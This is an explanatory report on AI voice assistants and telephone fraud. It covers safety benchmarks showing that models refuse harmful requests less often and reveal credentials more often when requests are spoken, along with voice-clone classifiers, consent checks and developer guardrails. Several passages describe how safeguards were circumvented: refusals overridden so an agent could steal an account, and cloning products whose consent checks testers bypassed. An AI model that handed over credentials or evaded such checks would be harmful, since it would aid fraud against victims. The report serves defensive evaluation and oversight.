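The figures in the harmful column are probably too low. In a check against human annotators, GPT-5.5 gave the harmful label to only 57% of the answers that the humans considered harmful, and it labeled most of the others borderline. The sum of the harmful and borderline columns is more reliable, though it includes many answers about stereotypes, which have little to do with crime.

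OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 gave the fewest harmful answers, but it misunderstood nearly one in ten requests. These misunderstandings offer little protection against a fraudster, who can repeat the request.

The table combines spoken requests with written ones accompanied by silence or noise. Across all eight models, the odds of a harmful or borderline answer were about 2.6 times as high for spoken requests as for text alone. A model that gave such answers to 10% of written requests would give them to about 23% of spoken ones. Attaching a silent recording to a written request multiplied the odds by about 1.7. Background noise raised the odds no more than silence did, so difficulty recognizing speech can't be the whole explanation.

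Most of this effect came from the open models. Phi-4-Multimodal gave harmful or borderline answers up to 44% of the time, even though Microsoft had given it safety training and tested it with speech in eight languages. Qwen3-Omni, also open, was hardly affected.

Models also gave harmful answers less often in English (5.1% of answers) than in the other four languages (10.0%). Voxtral's rate was 14% in English and 28% in Spanish and French. The German results were not clearly worse than the English ones after Savoldi and colleagues adjusted for differences between models, requests and speakers. The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of language. Developers have plenty of training material in all five languages, so results may well be worse in less common ones. Savoldi and colleagues also examined the documentation of 38 speech models and found safety tests in languages other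 than English reported for only three.

Accents had a smaller effect. Thirteen of the 18 people who recorded in English were not native speakers, and their accents made a negligible or no detectable difference in five of the eight models. GPT-realtime-2 had the largest gap, apparently because it more often misunderstood non-native speakers and gave them harmless but irrelevant answers. Such misunderstandings are mainly a problem for honest users. OpenAI's accent test of GPT-4o found no variation by accent, but it used synthetic speech.

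RedVox has no category for fraud, scams, impersonation or privacy. Some of its crime requests may involve fraud, but it does not report separate results for them. Every spoken item also came with typed text and consisted of a single exchange, unlike a phone call.

### The same request, written and spoken

Wang and colleagues made a more direct comparison in VoxSafeBench by presenting each harmful request as text, as clear synthetic speech, and as synthetic speech with varied accents, ages and emotions, sometimes with background noise. They also gave the models invented credentials, such as card numbers, passwords and one-time codes, and asked the models to repeat, reformat, check or save them. The correct response was to leave the credential out. The table gives the English results for text and clear speech. GPT-4o-Audio has no text results because it didn't accept text-only input.

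| Model | Refused harmful requests, text | Refused harmful requests, speech | Revealed credentials, text | Revealed credentials, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5% | 92.1% | 19.4% | 81.1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3% | 92.2% | 66.8% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% | 98.2% | 69.9% | 62.8% |
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4% | 98.5% | 55.1% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | – | 97.0% | – | 65.8% |

In VoxSafeBench, models still refused harmful requests when they were spoken, and the Gemini models refused more often. This agrees with OpenAI's 2024 result and seems to contradict RedVox, but much of the conflict comes from which models were tested. Both independent tests included Qwen3-Omni, which changed little in either. Voxtral and Phi-4-Multimodal, which did worst in RedVox, were not in VoxSafeBench. RedVox also counted borderline answers and stereotypes, while this part of VoxSafeBench covered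 only explicit harm. Whether refusals carry over to speech probably depends on how each developer trained its model, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about another.

Varied voices and background noise changed the English refusal rates by no more than 0.7 percentage points. In Chinese, the three commercial models' refusal rates fell by 2.5 to 3.4 points. These figures may understate the effect of accents, because Wang and colleagues discarded any clip that speech-recognition software couldn't transcribe accurately. That removed 9.2% of the African English clips and 6.8% of the Indian English clips, and the discarded clips were presumably among the hardest to understand.

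The results are much worse for the credential tests, which are the closest that either benchmark comes to telephone fraud. Gemini-3-Pro revealed credentials about four times as often in speech as in text. Gemini-3-Flash revealed them in 88.8% of the spoken English examples, even though it correctly labelled 98% of those examples as sensitive when asked.

The scoring is strict, since people may have good reasons to want their own card number read back to them. But a scammer who wants a victim's one-time code needs an assistant that will record it and pass it on. Fang and colleagues had to override some of GPT-4o's refusals to handle login details before their agent could steal an account. If a model refuses to handle credentials less often when the request is spoken, a fraudster has fewer refusals to override.

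In varied speech, Gemini-3-Pro revealed other kinds of private information, such as a person's health or relationships, far more often in Chinese (68.0% of cases) than in English (22.3%). But in the text experiment by Yuan and colleagues, GLM-4.6 was more cautious in Chinese, breaking off scam conversations far more often than in English.

VoxSafeBench includes financial crime among its 20 kinds of explicit harm but gives no separate result for it, and has no result for scams. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) compares categories for two open models, Phi-4 and Qwen2-Audio. Requests involving financial crime and privacy violations were among those they refused most often. This is mildly encouraging, but a fraudster can ask for a sales call or a customer-service script without mentioning a crime.

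### Who is speaking, how and where

Sometimes the words are harmless and only the sound suggests a problem. If a child asks how to use a power drill, the assistant should send the child to an adult. If someone with slurred speech asks for directions to drive home, it should suggest a taxi. VoxSafeBench tests such cases by keeping the words the same and changing only the voice or the background. Before each case, Wang and colleagues reminded the model that the speaker, the delivery and the surroundings might matter, without saying which of these did.

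They also asked the models directly about each sound, for example whether the speaker was a child or an adult. In each cell below, the first figure is how often the model identified the sound when asked, and the second is how often it took the sound into account when answering the original request, by giving a warning or declining.

| Audible sign | GPT-4o-Audio | Gemini-3-Pro | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
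| Child speaking | 57.5% / 0% | 83.1% / 39.5% | 90.0% / 0.5% |
| Slurred speech | 92.8% / 2.7% | 92.5% / 76.1% | 61.2% / 12.6% |
| Angry speech | 26.7% / 0% | 64.3% / 16.3% | 44.0% / 0% |
| Other people within earshot of a private conversation | 57.5% / 8.3% | 91.5% / 94.3% | 61.0% / 14.3% |

Qwen3-Omni could nearly always identify a child's voice, but it almost never adjusted its answer. Adding a written statement that the speaker was a child raised Gemini-3-Pro's rate of appropriate responses from 39.5% to 85.0%. These models could often recognize a child's voice and respond well when told in writing that the speaker was a child, but they often failed to adjust their answers based on the voice alone.

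Most of the speech was synthetic, which could have made the signs harder to notice. To check this, three adults recorded the scripts for some of the tests, including angry speech and people within earshot. The average results changed by at most 3.2 points.

This weakness could matter to a victim who turns to an assistant for help. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant how to buy gift cards while Sergeant Mills, on speakerphone, tells her to hurry. Her question is ordinary, but the pressure from the caller should prompt a warning. Wang and colleagues didn't test this situation, but they found that Gemini-3-Pro responded appropriately to anger only 32% of the time, even when the text stated the emotion. The models might handle fear better or worse.

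### Fraudulent callers and current models

In RedVox and this part of VoxSafeBench, the speaker is the person who wants help, such as an app user who asks ChatGPT aloud for a scam script. Neither benchmark covers a fraudulent developer who gives the assistant written instructions before a call in which only the victim speaks to it. To refuse during the call, the model would have to infer from the victim's confusion or fear that its instructions serve a fraud.

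The results also come from ordinary requests. Deliberate attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, including with manipulated audio, can lower its refusal rates much further.

The models tested differ from the voice assistants people use now. GPT-4o-Audio was withdrawn before Wang and colleagues finished their follow-up tests. The Gemini models in both benchmarks accept recordings, but they are different products from Gemini 3.8 Live. Neither team tested GPT-Live or Grok Voice 3.0. Savoldi and colleagues found no published account of safety training or guardrails for Grok's earlier voice agent.

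OpenAI compared GPT-Live only with its previous voice models, so there is no public figure comparing GPT-Live's refusals in speech and in text. Outside researchers could produce one cheaply. Savoldi and colleagues spent about $17 running the published RedVox items through GPT-realtime-2. A useful comparison for fraud would need new recordings, with some volunteers asking for help with a scam and others playing the person who answers the phone.

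## How do providers stop an assistant from speaking in a real person's voice?

A provider knows which voice its assistant should use, so it can catch a copied voice by treating any other voice as a fault. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-4o in 2024. The provider doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions, whereas a model has to recognize a request for a scam script as a scam before it can refuse. Catching copied voices is harder when customers supply their own, because the provider then has to find out whose voice each one is.

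### Keeping GPT-4o to its preset voices

GPT-4o takes its preset voice from a short sample, so OpenAI had to train it to copy only that voice. OpenAI did this in post-training, the stage when a developer teaches a model how to behave after it has learned from large amounts of data. In the training examples, people spoke to the model in many different voices, but the response it was trained to give was always in the preset voice.

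Training like this makes a wrong voice unlikely but doesn't rule it out. In testing, GPT-4o imitated the user's voice on rare occasions. A fraudster would gain little from that fault, because an assistant that called Ruth and imitated her would be speaking to her in her own voice. The greater danger is that someone gives the model a clip of Daniel and it continues in his voice.

OpenAI's output classifier is meant to catch GPT-4o speaking in a voice other than the assistant's own while the audio is still being generated. It doesn't need to identify whose voice it is, so a private person gets the same protection as a president, and OpenAI doesn't need a recording of either.

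When a check runs during speech, using a longer stretch of audio makes the comparison more reliable but lets the listener hear more of the wrong voice before the system can act. In the invented call to Ruth, Daniel speaks for only twenty seconds. OpenAI has not published the classifier's internals, including how much audio it needs and how close a match has to be.

### How software compares two voices

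The standard method starts by turning each clip into a speaker embedding, the list of numbers that some cloning systems also use. Mathematically, the list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow. Developers train the software so that two clips of the same person produce arrows that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

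Here |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Real embeddings often contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the preset voice has the vector (3, 4) and a new clip has the vector (4, 3). Both have a length of 5, so the similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. A second clip, with the vector (4, −3), scores (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. If the developer sets the threshold at 0.7, the software accepts the first clip as the preset voice and rejects the second.

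Real scores are less clear-cut. Züfle, Klejch and colleagues (2026), in *F-Actor*, built a small full-duplex model that takes its voice from a speaker embedding, and measured how well voices matched their targets. The average similarity was 0.62 in the synthetic conversations they used for testing, and 0.35 when they swapped the speakers' embeddings so that each voice had the wrong target. Their own model's speech averaged 0.54. A threshold of 0.45 would separate the two matched averages from the mismatched one, but individual clips vary, so some wrong voices would still pass and some right ones would be rejected. Raising the threshold would reduce the first kind of error and increase the second.

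Züfle and colleagues also compared the first and last segments of each speaker's part in a conversation. In the original conversations, the average similarity was only 0.38, compared with 0.25 for segments from two different speakers. A threshold of 0.45 would reject the average pair from the same speaker. Similarity probably drops because a single segment contains so little speech, and a classifier that has to act within seconds has the same problem.

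OpenAI may use a different method altogether. Its task is also easier in some ways, because it has only a few preset voices to check, can make as many recordings of each as it likes, and gets the audio straight from the model without background noise.

### What OpenAI's scores imply

OpenAI tested the classifier on three kinds of deviation: speech in other preset voices, clips in which GPT-4o had copied a voice from its prompt, and various human recordings. It reported a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1.0 for English, and a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 1.0 for other languages. OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was minimal.

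These scores don't include the false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary conversations that the classifier would wrongly end. Estimating it requires an assumption about the mix of clips in the test. If OpenAI used 1,000 deviations and 1,000 ordinary clips, a recall of 1.0 would mean 1,000 correct alarms. If those made up 96% of all alarms, about 42 more were false, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 4.2%.

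If one in 1,000 everyday conversations contained a deviation, 100,000 conversations would produce 100 correct alarms and about 4,160 false ones, so only about 2% of the alarms would be correct.

The even split is an assumption, because OpenAI hasn't published the real mix. The result depends heavily on the mix, so the table repeats the calculation for other mixes, using the same English scores.

| Deviations as a share of the test clips | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms, at one deviation per 1,000 conversations |
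|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37.5% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 18% |
| 1% | 0.04% | 70% |

The true false-alarm rate was probably below 4.2%, since an app that cut off one ordinary conversation in 24 would have been very frustrating to use. A provider could still reasonably accept low precision, because interrupting a conversation does less harm than letting through a real person's voice that could be used in a scam.

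The perfect recall also needs some caution because OpenAI doesn't say how many deviations the test included. If a classifier catches all *n* deviations in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level, which is 3% for 100 deviations and 0.3% for 1,000. OpenAI counted only "meaningful" deviations, without defining the term. The hardest case is presumably a person whose natural voice resembles one of the presets, and a general set of human recordings may contain few such people.

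OpenAI hasn't published comparable scores for GPT-Live, but its red teamers found that the model behaved acceptably on voice cloning even before safety training.

### Custom voices and consent

Some customers, such as a company that already uses one actor in all its advertising, want a custom voice. The provider can't reject such a voice for being different from the presets, so it has to do most of its checking when the customer creates the voice. A mistake then affects every later call that uses the voice.

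The provider needs evidence that the speaker in the voice sample agreed to have their voice copied. A consent recording can provide this evidence, but only if the provider checks that the same person is speaking in the recording and the sample.

OpenAI checks that the same person speaks in two recordings before it creates a custom voice. In the first, the speaker reads a fixed sentence, available in 16 languages, and the system fails the recording if the words differ from the script. The customer then uploads a sample of up to 60 seconds, which OpenAI rejects if the speaker doesn't match the first recording. Only eligible customers can do this, after contacting OpenAI's sales team, and each organization can make at most 20 voices from recordings. The voices work in GPT-Live and in OpenAI's text-to-speech service.

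Microsoft also uses the consent recording to verify that the speaker is the person in the sample. In the recording, speakers give their own name and the name of the company that will use the voice. The customer enters both names separately, and they must match the recording, so consent for one company doesn't cover another. OpenAI's consent statement names only OpenAI, not the customer who will use the voice.

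SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, transcribes a spoken passphrase live to confirm that the speaker is present and agrees, according to xAI's *Custom Voices*. Its software then compares embeddings of the passphrase and the longer recording. The company says customers can't clone a voice from an existing recording or clone anyone else's voice.

SpaceXSI's other pages fit poorly with that statement. xAI's *Clone your voice* invites customers to upload a recording or make one in the browser, though it still requires a matching passphrase. The developer documentation, also titled xAI's *Custom Voices*, lets customers with an enterprise contract create a voice through their own software. They need only send an audio file, and the documentation mentions no passphrase or consent recording. SpaceXSI may vet these customers in some other way, but it doesn't describe one. It offers custom voices only in the United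 States, excluding Illinois, presumably because of that state's strict biometric data law.

ElevenLabs sells instant voice cloning from $6 a month and professional cloning, which uses a separate verification process, from $22, according to the software company Fora Soft. Customers can make a professional clone only of their own voice, so anyone who wants one of another person's voice has to ask that person to create, verify and share it. According to ElevenLabs' *Can I share an AI-generated voice in the Voice Library?*, the company's public library accepts professional clones verified by a human but not instant ones.

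The table compares the safeguards that the companies describe, except for the entry on instant cloning, which reflects an outside test in 2025.

| Type of voice | What the speaker records | Speaker matched to sample? | Specific block on famous voices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from a recording | A fixed consent sentence | Yes | None described |
| OpenAI, from a description | Nothing | No sample | A rule against imitation |
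| Microsoft | A statement with the speaker's and company's names | Yes | None described |
| SpaceXSI, standard | A passphrase | Yes | None described |
| SpaceXSI, enterprise software | No consent recording mentioned | None described | None described |
| ElevenLabs, instant | Nothing in 2025, when users ticked a box | Not in 2025 | Yes |
| ElevenLabs, professional | A verification of the customer's own voice | Yes | Yes |

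The companies that compare speakers don't publish how often the comparison is wrong. They could measure this fairly easily by pairing consent recordings with samples from other people and counting how many pairs pass.

Even a perfect comparison shows only that two recordings contain the same voice, so the provider also needs to know that the consent recording is genuine. A live passphrase gives some evidence of this. OpenAI and Microsoft accept consent recordings as uploaded files, and their published instructions don't mention any check that a file is genuine. They may run undisclosed checks, since publishing the details could help people defeat them.

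### Voices from a written description

OpenAI also lets developers create a voice without recording anyone. They describe the accent, apparent age, pitch, texture and pace, and the system generates a matching voice. All API customers can use this feature, but it works only with GPT-Live. Each organization can save up to 100 of these voices. OpenAI's *Create voice* lists a version of the underlying model dated October 8, 2026, so the feature is probably quite new.

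OpenAI's rules forbid children's voices and voice descriptions that ask for a named person, a public figure or a fictional character. Developers also have to tell listeners that the speech is AI-generated. OpenAI's guide doesn't describe any software that enforces the ban on imitation, and the company hasn't published any test of how closely a description can reproduce a real voice.

Reproducing Daniel's voice this way would probably be difficult. Ruth knows details of his speech that a stranger would struggle to describe, and a description such as "a young man with a slightly hoarse voice" fits many people. Celebrities might be easier to approximate, since listeners who already expect to hear them may accept a rough likeness. OpenAI warns that different customers may get similar voices, so a generated voice could also resemble a real person's by accident.

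For a fraudster posing as Sergeant Mills, the feature works as well as cloning. One of OpenAI's examples is a request for "a calm, reassuring adult voice" for customer support, and a fraudster would want the sergeant to sound much the same. A consent check can't prevent this because there is no real speaker to ask. Large libraries of ready-made voices, such as the thousands ElevenLabs offers, present the same problem.

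### Blocking famous voices

ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?* describes an additional safeguard that detects and prevents clones resembling prominent public figures, whose voices are the easiest to find. Its main purpose is to limit misinformation. The company doesn't explain how the system works, but a natural design would compare each new sample with stored voice embeddings of each protected figure.

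False matches become more likely as software makes more comparisons. If each comparison has a probability *p* of a false match and the list contains *N* people, the chance that an innocent customer matches at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, assuming the errors are independent. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 500 people on the list, that chance is 39%. To avoid rejecting those customers, the provider would have to set a much stricter threshold, and would then miss more of the celebrities. A consent check doesn't have this problem because it compares only two recordings. It also protects Daniel, who would never be on a list of prominent people.

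OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceXSI don't describe any such list for voices made from recordings. They have less need of one if their consent checks work, because those checks would block the voice of a politician who hasn't consented, as they would anyone else's. A list would still help when a consent check fails. It would need exceptions, though, because some famous people sell the use of their voices. The reading app Speechify, for example, offers licensed versions of Snoop Dogg's and Gwyneth Paltrow's voices.

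How well ElevenLabs' block works is unknown. In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED about the misuse of their voice tools (Joint Economic Committee, *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation*, 2026). In her letter to ElevenLabs, she asked how many attempts to clone a no-go voice the company had detected, how many it had stopped in real time and what success rate it estimated (letter published by the Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She also asked how the company checks that audio submitted for verification is authentic. None of the four companies appears to have published its answers.

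### Outside tests of cloning products

Outside researchers have tested standalone cloning products more often than the custom voices inside assistants. The best-known test is the 2025 Consumer Reports review, in which ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo cloned a voice from public audio without checking that the speaker had consented. In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Brookman (2025) explains that the researchers chose free or inexpensive products with a range of safeguards and tried to clone one employee's voice with each.

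The other two products, Resemble AI and Descript, required the customer to speak a particular phrase. According to NBC Miami, the researchers also got around Resemble AI's check easily, while Descript's was somewhat effective. This explains why some accounts of the review count four products as inadequate and others count five.

The review used only one person's voice, so it can't show how often a check such as Descript's would fail. For the four products without a technical check, one success is fairly convincing evidence that other voices would work too, since nothing in the process depended on whose voice it was.

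Consumer Reports also found that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name and an email address to make an account and clone a voice. Brookman recommends collecting credit card details so that investigators can connect a fraudulent recording to a customer. Criminals can use stolen cards, but a card still gives investigators more information than an email address. He also recommends that speakers read a unique script. This would make consent harder to fake than with OpenAI's sentence, which is the same for every English speaker.

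OPB's *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* (2024) covers a separate test of political voices. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, studied six popular cloning tools and concluded that such tools were "wide-open to abuse in elections."

No one appears to have repeated the Consumer Reports review on all six products, and the closest thing to a retest covers only Speechify. In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to investigate the company. The group's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which UCLA law students prepared, describes tests with the voices of one private person and one public figure who had not licensed theirs. Speechify blocked neither voice. By then the company was showing customers a script to read as well as the box to tick, but the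 testers found that the script did not work as a consent check.

The testers also used Speechify to clone President Biden's voice from a speech and deliver the message from the 2024 New Hampshire robocall. That robocall is probably the most famous misuse of voice cloning in the United States, yet Speechify didn't block a repeat two and a half years later. The complaint is an argument for legal action, so it presents only one side, but the tests are simple and a regulator could easily repeat them. The tests don't show whether ElevenLabs, PlayHT or Lovo have improved since 2025.

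The results also don't apply directly to assistants. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of the consent checks that protect custom voices in GPT-Live or Grok Voice. A researcher could run one by recruiting volunteers who agree to have their voices copied and having one try to register another's voice.

### Models that people can download

OpenAI runs its output classifier and consent check on its own computers, where customers can't switch them off. Developers give up that control when they publish an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Whoever runs the model can leave out any separate safety program that came with it.

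Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* proposes a "voice consent gate", which allows cloning only after the speaker has explicitly agreed. This helps honest developers, who might otherwise have to design a consent process themselves. However, a fraudster who runs the code on their own computer can delete the gate.

A developer can instead try to build the limit into the model. Züfle and colleagues trained F-Actor on conversations among only 52 synthetic speakers and restricted it to this pool to prevent cloning and impersonation, citing scams as a risk. The model, which they released with its training code, still accepts a speaker embedding made from five seconds of speech, but it has learned to use only embeddings from the pool.

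This limit is harder to remove than a consent gate because there is no separate program to delete. But Züfle and colleagues tested F-Actor only with voices from the pool, so they haven't shown what it does with an unfamiliar one. Other people could also train a version on more speakers. The original training took about two days on four high-end graphics processors, which a small company or an organized criminal group could easily afford.

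Züfle and colleagues also suggest that F-Actor is safer because it was trained only on synthetic speech and therefore sounds somewhat artificial. Sounding artificial is weak protection on the phone, since many participants in the ViKing experiment gave away information even though they said they had recognized the AI early on.

F-Actor would also make a poor scam caller because it speaks only English and had trouble keeping to an assigned story. Human raters gave its best version 3.0 out of 5 for keeping to the story, compared with 4.2 for the conversations in its test data. Some other full-duplex models, including MinMo and Voila, can take on a particular voice, but their developers had not released the full-duplex versions when Züfle and colleagues wrote their paper. Withholding a model is a stronger safeguard than a removable gate, though it also keeps the model from outside safety researchers.

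Consent checks at companies such as ElevenLabs can make voice cloning fraud less convenient, but they can't end it, because criminals can download cloning software. Brookman argues that scammers mostly use commercial products rather than build their own tools, and Paul Carpenter made the fake Biden recording with a subscription that cost a few dollars a month. A working consent check might have stopped him, or at least forced him to find another tool.

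## What can a developer who builds on an assistant add?

Sergeant Mills doesn't need a cloned voice, so someone has to monitor what the assistant says or does during his call. The provider can do this on its own servers, but any other monitoring is up to the developer.

| Safeguard | Who usually runs it | Can a fraudulent developer leave it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Live classifiers that can end a session | Provider | No |
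| Account monitoring and closure | Provider | No |
| Extra checks on the transcript or audio | Developer | Yes |
| Permission checks before payments and account changes | Developer | Yes |
| Telling people that they are talking to AI | Developer | Yes |

### What the provider supplies

Developers can use OpenAI's speech-to-speech models through its Realtime API. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (May 2026) describes classifiers that monitor these sessions and can halt a conversation that breaks the company's rules on harmful content. OpenAI gives no accuracy figures for the classifiers and doesn't say how early in a conversation they tend to act.

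The live checks on GPT-Live also have milder options, such as steering a reply or playing a spoken safety message, and OpenAI reserves ending the conversation for higher-risk cases. A provider can act on weaker evidence when the response is mild, because redirecting one sentence inconveniences an honest customer much less than ending the call.

A spoken warning could also reach the victim. In the ChatGPT app, the user hears it, and the user may be the criminal. On a phone call, Ruth would hear it in the middle of Sergeant Mills's instructions, which might well alarm her. But in many setups the developer's own software plays the audio, so a fraudulent developer could probably drop the message. The developer can't, however, keep a session running after OpenAI ends it.

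Hundreds of similar calls from a new account are easier to recognize as fraud than one call from a fake bank, so providers also monitor accounts over time. OpenAI applies the same monitoring, review and enforcement to GPT-Live as to its text models. It says this lets it measure how common abuse is, but the GPT-Live card doesn't include that measurement or the number of accounts closed.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on some of the operations they have shut down. In June 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts that used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for a fake-job scam, probably run from Cambodia. Anthropic's August 2025 report described a Telegram bot that used Claude to help romance scammers write their messages. Both cases involve text, like the scam-compound work that Gressel and colleagues documented, so they provide little evidence of how well a provider can detect fraudulent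 calls.

Monitoring is harder when the provider keeps no record of what a customer's users said. Under an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, OpenAI doesn't keep some API customers' prompts and responses after processing them. For these customers, OpenAI is developing Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI staff read them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* reports that the company planned to start introducing it in September 2026.

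Under this system, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer shares more. That works well for a hospital that wants to know whether an employee is misusing its assistant. But if the customer is the fraudster, the fraudster learns from the alert what OpenAI has noticed, and OpenAI has to decide with very little information whether to close the account. OpenAI offers the arrangement only to approved customers, which may keep most fraudsters out.

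### Checks on actions

OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes three kinds of guardrails in the company's Agents SDK, a software kit for building AI agents. Input guardrails check the user's request, output guardrails check the agent's final answer, and tool guardrails check the agent's use of tools, which are functions that look something up or take an action.

Input and output guardrails can miss what happens between them. Suppose a bank's reception agent answers a call and passes it to a payments agent. The input guardrail runs only on the first agent and the output guardrail only on the last. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore recommends putting a check next to any tool that has real consequences. This tool guardrail runs every time the agent tries to use the tool and can reject the request before any money moves.

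Input guardrails run at the same time as the model by default to save time, so the agent may already have used a tool before a guardrail flags a problem. A developer can make the model wait for the check instead, and the delay is clearly worth it for payments.

A guardrail can also fail to run, for example because the developer entered an invalid model name. When this happens in OpenAI's separate guardrails library, the request goes through by default. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe" mode, even though the request goes unchecked. Developers can instead choose a strict mode that raises an error. Unlike the library's default, OpenAI's advice for sensitive cybersecurity work is that the software should refuse an action if its review times out. Banks would do well to follow that advice.

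The developer can require approval for the most serious actions. When the agent requests one, the software pauses until a person or an automated policy approves or rejects it. The pause can last for days, because the software can save the task and resume it later. Developers have to build this themselves. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an automatic reviewer, but applications built with the Agents SDK don't inherit it.

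GPT-Live makes these checks more important because it leaves the work to a backend, which may be another model or the developer's own software. According to OpenAI, the developer's application is responsible for permissions, confirmations and business records in every case. If a caller interrupts, the assistant stops speaking but the backend keeps working.

OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* gives the example of a caller who tries to change someone else's appointment. The developer's code has to block the change first and then instruct the assistant to explain why. The developer should test this by checking both the reply and the appointment record, because an assistant can refuse a request that the backend has already carried out.

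### Handing the call to a person

Some companies would rather buy these controls than build them. In July, OpenAI (2026) introduced Presence for voice and chat agents that deal with customers. Each agent gets only the information and access it needs for one job, and the company using Presence decides which actions need approval and when an employee should take over. Depending on the deployment, OpenAI also provides session records and a history of the agent's actions. After a fraud, the company could use these records to check whether an assistant took part.

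Presence also runs OpenAI's English-language phone support, where it verifies callers and resolves 75% of problems without a person. OpenAI reports that improvements cut the share of calls passed to staff by 15 percentage points in ten days. This is good for ordinary support, but its effect on fraud is unclear, because an employee might have noticed something wrong on some of the calls that are no longer transferred. OpenAI doesn't publish how often the agent accepts an impostor or rejects a genuine customer.

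### The cost of checking live speech

An assistant's words are harder to check than its actions, because the listener hears the words straight away. According to the early 2026 version of OpenAI's *Guide* to live voice agents, these agents support only output guardrails, which run once every 100 characters by default. At a typical speaking rate of about 15 characters a second, that is nearly seven seconds of speech. A request such as "Please read me the code we just sent you" is about 40 characters long, so it fits easily between two checks.

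The check may still finish in time, since a model can generate speech faster than the software plays it. If it doesn't, the developer's server can send GPT-Live a corrective instruction, but OpenAI points out that this can't take back what the listener has already heard.

A developer can instead hold the speech until a check approves it. The check has to control the audio, because GPT-Live can keep talking if only the backend's answer is held. Each check adds silence, and participants in the ViKing experiment complained about slow replies, so an honest company has a commercial reason to keep its checks short. A chained design avoids part of this problem, and OpenAI's *Voice agents* still suggests it for developers who want to check the text between stages.

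Other software checks the caller's words instead. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes checking a transcript of each spoken turn before the model replies. This suits a company worried about abusive callers. But when an assistant makes a scam call, the words being checked are the victim's. The method also depends on detecting when a turn has ended, and GPT-Live doesn't mark the ends of turns.

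False alarms accumulate over a call. If an assistant speaks for half of a five-minute call, it produces about 2,250 characters and goes through 22 checks. If each check wrongly objects once in a thousand times, the share of ordinary calls with at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999²² ≈ 2.2%

A bank that takes 100,000 calls a day would interrupt about 2,200 of them. If each check is wrong once in a hundred times, the bank would interrupt about 20% of calls. This assumes that the errors are independent. In practice they probably cluster in the same calls, such as conversations about passwords, so fewer customers would experience errors, but those who did would experience more of them.

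A sensible developer would match the response to the strength of the evidence, as OpenAI does with GPT-Live. After one alarm, the developer could disable the payment tool for the rest of the call while the conversation continues, and the customer might not notice. After several, the developer could bring in an employee.

### AudioGuard

Most of these checks read a transcript, so they miss anything that only the sound reveals. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) describes a guardrail that examines both the sound and the transcript. One part, SoundGuard, checks the audio for children's voices, the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, and sounds such as gunfire. The other part transcribes the speech with OpenAI's Whisper model and passes the text to TextGuard, a small language model trained to sort it into 15 kinds of risk, including fraud, or label it safe.

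Each part produces scores between 0 and 1, and the developer writes rules that combine them. A rule against fraud in a celebrity's voice might be:

block if (public-figure score ≥ 0.5) and (fraud score ≥ 0.5)

A recording that scored 0.9 for the voice and 0.4 for fraud would pass this rule. The developer can change a rule or its thresholds without retraining either part, which is convenient because a cloning service and a customer-support line need different rules.

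To test the system, Kang and colleagues created AudioSafetyBench, which contains 13,535 English examples and translations of some of them into 16 other languages. It includes harmless recordings, such as news reports, that contain alarming words or sounds. They also used four existing test sets. They counted an answer as correct only if the system got both the content and the voice or sound right. The table shows the results on the three parts of AudioSafetyBench and the average over all seven sets.

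| System | Speech | Sounds without speech | ElevenLabs recordings | Average over seven sets | Time per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 83.2% | 87.6% | 89.0% | 87.1% | 1.4 seconds |
| Gemini 3 | 35.7% | 74.9% | 73.2% | 74.0% | 3.2 seconds |
| GPT-Audio | 28.9% | 72.0% | 40.0% | 67.2% | 2.5 seconds |

The large gap on speech comes almost entirely from recognizing voices. On content alone, TextGuard scored 93.6% and Gemini 3 93.4%. Kang and colleagues asked the general-purpose models to name any celebrity they heard. OpenAI has trained some of its models not to do this, so GPT-Audio may have lost points for following its privacy training. The comparison still shows that a developer who wants to detect famous voices needs a dedicated tool.

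That strength is poorly suited to telephone fraud. SoundGuard has labels for public figures and children, so it would treat Daniel, Ruth and the Fideuram chairman's lawyer as unknown speakers, and it has no label for synthetic speech in general. TextGuard could recognize what Sergeant Mills says as fraud, but Kang and colleagues don't discuss fraud as a separate category, as they do crime and misinformation.

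The AudioGuard paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate, so a bank couldn't use its accuracy figures to work out how many legitimate calls the system would interrupt. All three human annotators had to agree on an example before it entered the test. This probably removed many ambiguous cases, and scam calls are often ambiguous until the caller asks for money.

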